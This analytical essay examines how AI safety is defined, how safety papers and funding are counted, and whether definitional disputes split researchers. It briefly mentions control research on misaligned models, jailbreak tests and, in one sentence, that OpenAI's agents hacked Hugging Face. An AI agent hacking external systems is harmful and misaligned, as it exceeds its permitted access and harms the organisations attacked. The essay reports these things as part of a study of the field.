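Developers have a good case for defining safety in terms of their products. A university team can show that a model gives dangerous advice, but the developer can retrain it, restrict it or decide not to release it. Staff also need goals they can test. Engineers can test whether a model stops when an authorised person tells it to, but the goal "prevent harm from AI" gives them little idea of what to do.

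The developers also see the models first. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that they have technical knowledge that regulators and outsiders may lack, and that a law prescribing every safeguard could soon be out of date. In a document that De and colleagues quote, OpenAI goes further, arguing that it has to work at the cutting edge to deal with the effects of AGI and that advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI wants to build AGI anyway, so this argument serves its interests. Early access is a reason to involve developers in safety testing, but it doesn't show that they should have the final say on the results.

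The main objection is that a company that defines safety also grades itself. It can choose the harms, write the tests, set the pass mark and decide what to publish, all while competitors are trying to launch first. Microsoft, for example, chose the 15 behaviours in its evaluations and used one of its own models, MAI-Thinking-1, to generate the published examples of how to test them. This is a reasonable way to start a testing programme, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts Microsoft's judgement.

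The companies have offered several replies. Anthropic has an independent trust that helps guide its leadership. OpenAI has a board committee on safety and security, though its original members included the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Google has argued that companies can regulate themselves, alone or jointly with governments, in the vast majority of cases. But it made an exception for uses of AI that could transform society, writing that "to delegate such decisions to companies would be undemocratic". If Google meant this, the remaining dispute is about which decisions the exception covers. Releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon seems a strong candidate.

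The accord's external auditor most directly addresses the concern that developers alone assess their own safeguards. Kumari explains in *US AI accord* that an outside evaluator would assess them too. Zuckerberg argued that several layers of audits and reviews should make people more confident that each lab's technology will work as intended.

The signatories have offered to let outsiders do some of the checking, but have given them very little say in how safety is defined. They asked auditors to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. An auditor could catch a company whose monitoring didn't work. But an auditor could also confirm that a filter blocks 99% of the requests it was built to block without asking whether it should block others, or whether 99% is enough. The companies will also meet to write the shared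 standards themselves.

The agreement also does not impose penalties, name auditors or put a federal agency in charge. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Similarly, De and colleagues found that in the older documents the companies accepted plenty of responsibility without making clear what would happen if they failed. The signatories did acknowledge that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law. A better sign that the audits matter would be a published report showing that a company delayed a release because an auditor found a serious fault.

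### "AI resilience"

Even a developer that tested its own models perfectly couldn't prevent harm from a competitor's model or a stolen one. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers more than OpenAI's products and includes biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and effects on young people.

Resilience usually means the ability to withstand a shock and recover from it. In biosecurity, for example, detecting an outbreak earlier would save lives whether or not the attacker had used AI, and whichever company's model was involved. A project to improve detection could therefore reduce harm from AI without studying an AI system. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, it would probably count as AI safety if it aimed to reduce that harm, but many engineers would call it public health.

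The OpenAI Foundation's programme differs from a catastrophic-risk funder's in what it includes and how it groups the work. A study of whether chatbots make teenagers lonelier could fit the foundation's heading on young people, but it would have been ineligible for Coefficient Giving's governance call, which required every proposal to bear on global catastrophe. The foundation places biosecurity under an AI label, while Longview Philanthropy supports work on both AI and biological threats but lists them as separate dangers. Governance, a major part of Coefficient's work, isn't one of the foundation's four headings, although a policy project might fit under any of them.

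It is doubtful that the hiring audit would qualify for funding. It concerns neither weapons nor hacking, and most job applicants are adults, so the researchers would have to present it as model safety. Grants for model safety also raise the self-grading problem again, because a foundation that partly owns an AI company has a financial interest in what researchers find about its models. The foundation could reduce this problem by letting outsiders choose those grants and by funding studies of OpenAI's models that the company can't veto.

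## Counting AI safety research

Counts of AI safety research differ in which papers they search and whether they treat bias as a safety topic. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, uses a broad definition that covers bias. Its data imply about 56,000 articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024. A tracker that appeared in 2026 covers three leading machine learning conferences and keeps bias in a separate class. It lists 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026. An audit of hiring software for bias would therefore probably count as safety research for ETO but not for the tracker. ETO's total is 24 times the tracker's, mostly because the two teams searched very different collections of papers.

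### From a definition to a classifier

ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended jobs in real-world conditions with "minimal adverse side effects". This is close to the engineering view because it concerns how a system performs in use, where the data may be unfamiliar or people may try to break the system.

ETO's definition, like the White House accord, depends on what developers intend. But unless there is evidence otherwise, ETO assumes they don't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. In its example, research on preventing a credit-scoring program from illegally discriminating by race counts as safety research even if the developer never mentioned discrimination.

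The definition also covers robustness, explainability, alignment, monitoring, tests of systems in use, training for users and developers, and work on building a particular idea of fairness into a system. It excludes arguments about what fairness is, most research on privacy, research agendas, studies of the field itself, and the use of AI against dangers from other sources, such as crime. It also excludes most policy research, which is usually about giving developers incentives. An article on how AI might eventually destabilise some governments would be too indirect to count. ETO calls its definition broad, but it would leave out much of the governance work that Coefficient Giving funds.

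ETO's *Documentation* explains how the team applied this definition to a set of articles far too large for anyone to read. Staff first read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant to AI safety or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of these articles using the same written definition, and agreed with the staff on 75% of them.

The team then developed 83 simple rules for voting on an article. Most looked for keywords or other patterns in the title and abstract, or checked where and when the article appeared. The team tested the rules on articles that staff had already marked, and kept each rule whose precision, the share of its votes that were right, was at least 74%.

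Next, they ran the rules on a larger set of mostly unmarked articles. The combined votes gave each article a provisional label, and the team trained a statistical model, the classifier, to predict these labels from the articles. They tested it on articles they had set aside. Staff agreed with 73.1% of its "safety" labels, and the classifier found 79.8% of the articles that staff had marked as safety. Finally, the team ran it on the English-language AI articles in a collection of more than 280 million scholarly works.

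### A count at three conferences

The tracker covers every paper accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025, 55,794 in all. Its makers had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and choose one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning mainly frontier models and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
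- general capabilities

The model classified 4.2% of all the papers as safety research. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026. This is roughly a 25-fold rise, but there were only nine safety papers in 2019. If the model missed nine more that year, the rise was about 12-fold. The recent growth is much more certain, because safety papers increased from 101 in 2023 to 744 in 2025 while the total number of accepted papers less than doubled.

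The model also sorted the safety papers into 17 subdomains. The largest is interpretability, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training, with 457. Explainability belongs to a different class, although it overlaps heavily with interpretability because both are about why a model produces a given output. Moving the interpretability papers to that class would lower the safety share from 4.2% to 3.0%.

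The tracker's makers acknowledge that much safety research appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts rather than at these conferences. Their count includes only nine papers on control, which aims to stop a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned, and two on AI welfare, but that doesn't mean few people study these subjects.

This count could miss the hiring audit. The model would probably classify it under ethics and fairness, and the pair might publish it at a specialist conference that the tracker doesn't cover.

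### Where the factor of 24 comes from

The figure of 56,000 is an estimate based on a rounded percentage. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation, and gives this as 21% of the total. Dividing 11,829 by 0.21 gives about 56,000, but because of the rounding, the total could be anywhere from 55,000 to 58,000. China's 6,772 articles, at 12% of the total, imply almost the same figure.

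*Still a drop in the bucket*, an earlier edition of ETO's count, put the number of safety articles from 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000, or roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO must have searched more than two million AI articles, about 40 times as many as the tracker's makers did. If 2% of the papers they searched were about safety, the tracker would list about 1,100, fewer than half as many as it does, so ETO found a smaller share of safety research despite using a broader definition. The size of ETO's collection therefore more than explains why its total is so much larger.

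Classifier error may have little effect on the total, because the articles wrongly included partly offset the safety articles missed. At 73.1% precision, about 41,000 of the 56,000 articles would be about safety. If those were 79.8% of all the safety articles in the collection, the true total would be about 51,000, or 8% lower than the classifier's count.

But this correction is right only if the classifier is as precise on AI research in general as it was in the test. The articles that staff marked came partly from conferences and workshops relevant to safety, so safety papers were probably much more common among them than in AI research in general. The full collection has more than two million articles, so if the classifier wrongly flagged even 1% of them, it would add over 20,000 articles, nearly half of the earlier total. ETO advises readers to treat its figures as estimates, and they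 could be quite far off.

### The same papers under a wider definition

Applying a wide and a narrow definition to the same papers would better isolate the effect of the definition. The tracker's data are public, so anyone can do this by adding the excluded classes back. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), allows a rough estimate of the result. The report used keywords to find papers on "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety. In 2025 these were between 7.6% and 8% of the papers at each of the tracker's three conferences, or about 950 papers in all.

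The tracker has 744 safety papers for 2025, a share of 6.1%. Using the wider definition by adding Stanford's 950 papers would raise the share to between about 8%, if Stanford's list includes all 744, and about 14%, if it includes none. The upper end is plausible, since *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a co-authorship study, found about as many papers purely on ethics as purely on safety.

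The choice of definition has a much larger effect on the trend. Stanford HAI reports that responsible AI's share at the general conferences has been flat since 2019, while the tracker shows that safety's share has grown greatly. Both could be right if safety papers have replaced papers on other parts of responsible AI. Stanford's keywords may also miss newer safety research that uses different vocabulary. A funder asking whether the field is growing faster than AI research as a whole would get opposite answers from these two sources.

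The two lists also differ in ways their definitions can't explain. Stanford's team found 641 papers on security and safety in 2025 at six conferences, including the tracker's three. The tracker's makers found more at just those three, with a definition that sounds narrower. Stanford may have counted some of the interpretability papers under transparency, but keywords and a language model will also sometimes classify the same paper differently.

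The collections of papers are unlikely to be the reason, because they are nearly the same size. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of safety, ethics and race in AI research, lists 12,319 papers at the three conferences in 2025, and the tracker lists 12,249.

Other counts are higher still. *Brainrot* (2026) covers the same three conferences plus several on language technology, and counts papers on safety topics related to generative AI. It reports over 2,000 safety papers for 2025, about 12% of the total, and about 600 for 2022, or 9%. The tracker lists 48 for 2022. The language conferences can't plausibly explain this difference, because about a third of their papers would have had to be about safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers only generative AI papers from selected companies and universities, and reports an even higher share of safety papers, especially among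 the companies.

| Count | Papers searched | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2019–2024 | Broad safety, including bias and explainability | About 56,000 |
| Conference tracker | Three conferences, 2025 | Frontier safety and misalignment | 744 (6.1%) |
| Stanford HAI | The same three conferences, 2025 | Responsible AI, including fairness and privacy | About 950 (8%) |
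| *Brainrot* | The same three plus language conferences, 2025 | Safety topics in generative AI | Over 2,000 (12%) |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Generative AI papers from selected institutions, January 2020 to March 2025 | "Safety & reliability" | 438 academic papers (14%) and 255 corporate ones (20%) |

### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. A company can do well with one rating agency and badly with another. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlation between any two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings.

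The agencies used 709 indicators between them. Berg and colleagues sorted these into 64 categories, averaged each agency's indicators within a category, and estimated how much each category contributed to the agency's overall rating. They could then divide the disagreement into three parts:

- *Scope* is what the agencies choose to assess. One might consider lobbying while another ignores it.
- *Measurement* is how they assess it. Two agencies might both rate labour practices, but one uses staff turnover and the other uses court cases.
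- *Weight* is how much each category matters in the final rating.

On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. The agencies disagreed even on some matters of public record. Their scores for whether a company has different people as chief executive and chair had a correlation of 0.59.

The split depends on the method and on which agencies are compared. Under another method, scope mattered as much as measurement. Scope's contribution also ranged from 12% for one pair of agencies to 81% for another. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that measurement also accounts for 56% of the disagreement about AI safety research.

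The three categories still fit the AI safety counts well. Scope covers whether to include research on bias, and measurement covers whether keywords, staff or a language model identify the papers. Weight doesn't affect a simple count, because every paper counts once, but it matters when analysts look only at influential work. For example, the American share of ETO's safety articles is 21% overall but 30% among the most cited tenth.

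Berg and colleagues compared ratings of the same companies, which avoided one further source of disagreement. People who count AI safety papers rarely search the same collection, and this is the most important difference between ETO's count and the tracker's.

### What to standardise first

Agreeing on a definition of AI safety would only address differences in scope. ETO's staff shared a definition and still disagreed about a quarter of the articles they both read. And if one team searched three conferences while another searched millions of articles, a common definition wouldn't make their counts comparable.

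People counting AI safety research could more usefully start with a shared list of papers. For each paper, they would publish its topic, whether they counted it as safety, and the rule or model they used to decide. A funder with the catastrophic-risk view could then use the same records as one with the broad view, but leave out the papers on bias.

This is close to what Berg and colleagues recommend for ESG ratings. They want companies to disclose comparable data, and rating agencies to match their indicators to common categories but keep their own methods. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ratings themselves because that would "set in stone an imperfect measure" and discourage improvements. An official definition of AI safety research could do the same, especially since whole topics in the field have appeared within a few years.

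Much of the necessary data already exists. ETO's *Documentation* describes a public file that adds an AI safety label to works in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly publications. Matching these labels to the tracker's would show which conference papers the two classify differently. If only ETO counts a paper on biased hiring, the difference is one of scope. Disagreement over a paper on defending models against attack would usually come from measurement, since both definitions include that subject. Checking a few hundred such papers by hand would give a rough split between scope and measurement, like the one for ESG ratings.

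### Who appears to lead

The ranking of institutions also depends on which articles are counted. In ETO's list for 2019 to 2024, Carnegie Mellon University comes first with 646 safety articles, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Among the most cited articles, Tsinghua ranks ahead of Carnegie Mellon.

The tracker gives a very different list. Its makers searched only for safety organisations, training programmes and funders they had chosen in advance, so a university that wasn't on their list couldn't appear. By the tracker's count, the organisations that led the most papers are MATS (48), a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors; Mila (46), an AI institute in Montreal; and Google DeepMind (42). Google DeepMind has the most papers with at least one affiliated author (107), followed by OpenAI (74) and Anthropic (51). The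 makers warn that their method overstated Mila's count of led papers, because it sometimes credited the institute with leading papers that its members had only co-written or mentored.

A ranking can change even when the definition apparently stays the same. ETO's earlier count, for 2018 to 2023, ranked Google first and listed American authors on 30% of the articles. In the newer edition, no company has more than 363 articles and the American share is 21%. The earlier figures imply about 13,500 articles with American authors, compared with 11,829 in the later period. Moving the period forward by one year shouldn't reduce the number in a growing field, so the most likely explanation is a change in the data or in how ETO matches authors to organisations.

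Country rankings can also change. The United States is well ahead of China in ETO's count, but in Stanford HAI's 2025 figures China has 812 responsible AI papers and the United States 394. A year earlier, the United States had 788 and China 322. Stanford considers the reversal consistent with China's lead in AI publishing overall. But the American count fell by exactly half in one year, which is surprising enough that a change of method is worth ruling out before drawing conclusions about national research effort.

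### Which funders the papers thank

The tracker's makers also searched the papers' acknowledgements for funders. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, appears in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in ten and the Future of Life Institute in eight. This fits Coefficient's position as the largest philanthropic funder, but the counts don't show how much each funder gave. An acknowledgement may reflect a large grant or a small part of one author's salary. The search covered only funders on the prepared list and only the first part of the acknowledgements.

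Most of the safety papers have no known connection to these funders or to the listed organisations. The makers found a connection for about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text they could retrieve, including five of nine papers in 2019 and 150 of 954 in 2026. Even on this fairly narrow definition, most of the growth has come from researchers outside the specialist safety organisations, and adding up specialist safety funders' grants would miss the funding for their work.

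## Counting the money spent on AI safety

The 13 philanthropic funders in Manifund's bulletin gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both figures are rough totals, added up from the bulletin as of 1 November 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, and most of the other 2026 figures are targets, forecasts or guesses. The bulletin leaves out AI companies' own safety teams, government institutes, and investment in firms that sell safety products.

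| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | A staff member's post about its plans |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A guess from $130M of grants it was finalising in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target on a hiring page that it has since removed |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | The most it plans to give, across all its causes |
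| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100M | A target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Recommendations from its main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | A guess, since it hasn't published its award totals |
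| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Grants up to 1 November, scaled up to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not listed | $10M | A guess from a pledge of €50M over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Donations up to 1 November, scaled up to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | A guess from the money its predecessor had left |
| **Total** | **$566M** | **$1.85B** | |

The 2025 column is more reliable because much of it comes from published grants. However, the figure for the Tactical Opportunities Fund is an estimate, and Longview's comes from a post by a member of its team.

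Longview's 2026 figure shows how much one guess can affect the total. In July, Manifund noticed that a running total on Longview's website had risen from $89 million to $266 million in about six months, and doubled the increase to get a full-year estimate of about $350 million. Manifund now uses Longview's old target of $200 million instead. The difference of about $150 million is larger than the 2026 figures for the seven smallest funders combined.

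### What Coefficient's figures cover

Manifund added up the public grants of two funds to reach $409 million for Coefficient Giving's 2025 giving: $324 million from Navigating Transformative AI and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, which may include some work unrelated to AI. Coefficient's own *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting new organisations). A table could reasonably list $409 million, $324 million or $351 million as "Coefficient, 2025". It could also mistakenly list the figure of over $1 billion that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which covers all the causes it funded that year.

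The $1 billion figure for 2026 has also changed in scope. In a May hiring notice for grantmakers, Coefficient described "around $1 billion" for AI safety and catastrophic biological risks together. By September, it expected to commit more than that to AI alone, and had separately given over $150 million to biosecurity.

Outsiders can't yet check this from the published grants. In Manifund's latest update, Coefficient's public lists for the same two funds showed about $287 million for 2026, less than the $352 million Coefficient says it committed in August alone. The lists don't include its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Grants also move between years or categories after publication. The 2025 figure for the catastrophic risks fund fell from $97 million in September to $85 million within weeks.

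Smaller funders' records have similar gaps. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database is missing about 123 grants worth $4.9 million. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) warned that the latest year's total depends largely on whether funders publish early or late, so an apparent fall in giving may only reflect a delay in reporting.

### Promised, recommended or paid

A funder can announce a target in one year, approve a grant in another and pay it in a third. For example, Manifund cites a September report by Inside Philanthropy that the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes, approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. The foundation counts approved agreements towards its goal of $1 billion in a year.

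The foundation's longer-term plans are even harder to put in a table. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, who heads its AI resilience programme, mentions $25 billion "in the years ahead" for resilience and curing diseases, but does not say how much would go to each. As of 1 November, the foundation had not published a list of the resilience grants it was finalising in June.

The foundation's zero for 2025 reflects a judgement about which grants count as AI safety funding. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), the foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 American community groups that December. The groups could spend the money on almost anything, so Manifund was probably right to leave these grants out. But a search for programmes with "AI" in their names would find them.

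The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes recommendations, which its donors then pay. It lowered its 2026 total by about $1.4 million in the two weeks after announcing it, and it withdrew one recommendation after part of the money had gone out. Its 2025 row also includes about $5 million that went to causes other than AI.

Money can also go unspent because there are too few people to choose grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient, says that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, most of which would otherwise sit in an account. Recruiters have a reason to emphasize the shortage, but elsewhere Coefficient also gives a lack of staff time as its main constraint.

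Counting a multi-year grant in full when the funder commits the money makes that year's spending look larger. In 2026 Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These two grants add more than $138 million to 2026 if counted when committed, or about $58 million to each of the first two years if spread evenly over their terms. The first figure is more useful for studying funders' decisions, and the second for studying how much research is going on.

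### Counting the same money twice

Money that one funder gives to another can be counted twice across different years. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact $25.6 million in 2025 to support it for three years, and BlueDot began making grants at scale in 2026. If BlueDot passes on some of Coefficient's money that year, adding the 2025 and 2026 totals would count that part twice, even if each total is correct.

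The overlaps that Manifund identifies within 2026 are small. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.8 million through Manifund's own platform, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into the first Lightcone Commons round. Even if all of BlueDot's $11 million also came from that year's Coefficient grants, removing these three overlaps would lower the $1.85 billion total by less than 1%. Other overlaps could be larger, because nobody has published full lists of the donors Longview advises or the contributors to Astralis.

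Dustin Moskovitz is Coefficient's main donor and is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants. Adding the two funders' totals would count that $29 million twice only if Coefficient included it in its own total.

Adding recipients' announcements to funders' figures is a more serious mistake, because it can count the same grant twice. For example, FAR.AI reported over $30 million in commitments during 2025, and its main supporters include three of the funders in the table. A researcher should use either funders' figures or recipients' figures for grants, but not both.

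### Money outside the table

Company spending is probably the largest omission. A few years ago, an analyst guessed how many safety researchers worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture. He multiplied that number by their salaries and doubled the result to cover other costs, which gave about $32 million a year. Anthropic had 164 employees in that estimate and now has 5,300. If 5% of them worked on safety, at the $600,000 a year each that the analyst assumed, Anthropic alone would spend about $160 million a year. The 5% is invented, and the real figure would depend on whether Anthropic counted people who train models to follow instructions.

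Companies also give products instead of cash. The Standard's *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefense effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters story, describes subsidised access to OpenAI's cybersecurity tools, training and technical support for organisations such as water utilities and community banks. A generous version of the security view would count this promise as AI safety funding, making it about as large as everything Coefficient expects to give to AI safety in 2026. But OpenAI sets the price of its own tools, so the $1 billion may be far more than the help costs to provide.

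Government institutes are easier to add because their budgets are public. AISI has about $80 million a year and its American counterpart has $10 million, which together would raise the 2025 total by about 16%. However, their financial years don't match calendar years. Adding them could also count some money twice, because AISI's Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million, includes money from Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund that may already be in the table.

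Including venture capital would change the total much more. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) counts $369 million invested in AI safety companies in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million in the first five months of 2026. Adding the 2025 figure would more than double Manifund's total. New Market Pitch sells market reports, so it has an incentive to present AI safety as a distinct and growing market. It counted only disclosed share sales of at least $300,000 by companies whose main activity is reducing harms and failures from AI. The largest in 2026 were $150 million sales by LMArena, which evaluates models, and Goodfire, which works on interpretability.

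Investment totals depend heavily on which companies are counted. Quartz's *The biggest AI startup fundraising rounds so far this year* (2025) lists $2 billion for Safe Superintelligence, an AI developer that says it focuses on safety. That investment alone is more than three times New Market Pitch's total for the year. Investors also buy shares hoping for a profit, and the company can spend their money on sales staff or on building more powerful models.

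Older totals have the same problem. *How the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried’s crypto empire has disrupted AI*, in The Seattle Times, gives a New York Times tally of more than $530 million that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had put into work on AI's dangers. At least $500 million of that was an investment in Anthropic, which leaves roughly $30 million for everything else.

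Some foundations make AI safety grants under other headings. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring scientists together to discuss AI risks. The foundation filed the 2026 grant, of $150,000, under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". Manifund's larger database, Trace, covers over 800 funders and could help identify more of these grants. But Manifund (2026) warns that AI assigned most of the database's subject labels and that some may be wrong.

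### Six grants, seven totals

Even complete records wouldn't produce one agreed total. Suppose that funders make six grants of $1 million each and publish every detail:

- an audit of a hiring model for bias
- tests of whether a jailbreak can make a chatbot help with a chemical weapon
- interpretability research on whether an advanced model hides its goals
- biosecurity software that screens orders for synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences
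- AI welfare research on whether models can suffer
- a child safety study of whether a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves

The table adds them up under four definitions of AI safety and three related labels.

| Definition or label | Clearly included | Doubtful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad view | Bias, jailbreaks, interpretability, child safety | Biosecurity, AI welfare | $4M–$6M |
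| Catastrophic-risk view | Jailbreaks, interpretability | Biosecurity | $2M–$3M |
| Engineering view | Child safety | Bias, jailbreaks | $1M–$3M |
| Security view | Jailbreaks | Biosecurity | $1M–$2M |
| Alignment | Interpretability | Bias, jailbreaks, child safety | $1M–$4M |
| AI ethics | Bias, child safety | None | $2M |
| AI resilience | Jailbreaks, interpretability, biosecurity, child safety | Bias | $4M–$5M |

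The DNA screening is doubtful under three of the definitions because it would also stop attackers who didn't use AI, and AI welfare is doubtful because the possible victim is the AI itself. The child safety study is the only one that clearly fits the engineering view, because it has a known product, known users and a recognised kind of harm. Whether three of the grants count as alignment depends on what the designers intended. If they wanted the chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, a successful jailbreak is an alignment failure, though many researchers would call it a security problem.

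The total could be $1 million under the security view and $6 million under the broad view, even if everyone agrees on who paid whom. Real grants differ in size, so a single decision about scope can change the total more than it does here. For example, including Coefficient's biosecurity grants would already add over $150 million to the 2026 total.

### Earlier totals

The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that total AI safety spending was about $9 million in 2017. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours later estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million on it in 2019. Comparing these estimates with the $566 million figure for 2025 does not reliably show that spending rose 14-fold in six years.

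But the 2019 estimate covered only one movement's money and relied on Open Philanthropy's grants database, while Manifund includes other donors and some targets and private figures. All these estimates also depend on when funders record long grants. Even for a single year, the uncertainty was large, with Toby Ord's estimate for 2020 ranging from $10 million to $50 million.

Coefficient's own figures are easier to compare over time because one organisation counts the same kind of commitment each year. Its commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Funding has grown very fast, but one donor's commitments don't show how quickly spending across the whole field has grown.

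### Money that depends on AI shares

Much larger sums may be coming from people who became rich by building AI. In a September interview, Berger cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expected the creation of about $370 billion in charitable assets if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed on the stock market (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If donors gave away 10% of that each year, the total would be roughly $40 billion a year, which is four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends but less than 10% of American philanthropy.

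The $40 billion is for every cause, including global health and animal welfare, and Berger said Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much of the new money it would handle. Most of the money isn't available yet. Anthropic listed in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story on KSL. Ben Morton Wright, a philanthropy consultant quoted in *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* in Spear's, said he had seen no "hard evidence of billions being committed" to big problems.

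The founders' pledges show how uncertain the amounts are, because the value of the pledges depends on Anthropic's share price. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued that pledge at $37.8 billion. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient.) At Anthropic's share price when it listed, the pledge was worth $112 billion.

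Berger thinks philanthropy should pay for some scrutiny of AI companies because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. Redwood Research, for example, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and it had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, worries that such scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If donors' wealth is mostly in AI shares, a fall in those shares leaves less money for the people who check the companies. If a serious AI accident caused the fall, demand for investigators would rise just as their funding shrank.

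When FTX collapsed in 2022, the Seattle Times reported that some AI safety grant recipients didn't know whether they could keep spending their grants or whether a bankruptcy court would take the money back. FTX failed because of fraud, but a research group that has hired staff based on promised funding would face the same problem if its funder lost the money in a stock market fall.

Some funders try to avoid conflicts of interest from financial ties to AI companies. Coefficient's default policy is to donate any stake it acquires in a for-profit AI company to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the AI policies it pays people to work on. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, moved that stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees.

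AI safety funding probably depends less on AI shares now than the forecasts suggest. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large part of OpenAI, accounts for about 13% of the expected 2026 total, while Coefficient's main donors made their fortune at Facebook. In July, Manifund noted that nearly all the other big funders had been giving for years and that few new donors had appeared. Funding will depend more on AI shares if Anthropic's employees become major donors. They could protect grantees by selling shares as soon as they are allowed to and paying for several years of work in advance, though this would make the total for that year look even larger.

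## Does the disagreement divide researchers and distort priorities?

Different definitions of AI safety make papers and grants hard to count, which mainly affects the people counting them. Critics say the disagreement also does more serious damage by splitting researchers into camps, and that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people AI is already harming. Some also worry that a vague term lets developers pass off ordinary improvements as safety research.

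### Two camps of researchers

The most ambitious attempt to measure a split is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (December 2025), by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language technology in general, and three specialise in ethics, fairness or trustworthy AI.

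Roytburg and Miller listed 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They kept every paper that matched at least one. This let in many irrelevant papers, so they had a language model read the titles and abstracts and remove papers that weren't mainly about either subject. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

The keywords also determined each paper's label. The 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords counted as safety, the 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords counted as ethics, and the remaining 609 counted as mixed.

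They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. They measured its *homophily*, the share of links that join members of the same group. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara work on safety and have all written papers with each other, and so have three ethics researchers, Dev, Ela and Finn. That makes six links, all within a group. If Ana also writes a paper with Dev, six of the seven links are within a group, so homophily is 86%. If the six people chose partners at random, homophily would average 40%, because each has two possible partners in their own group and three in the other.

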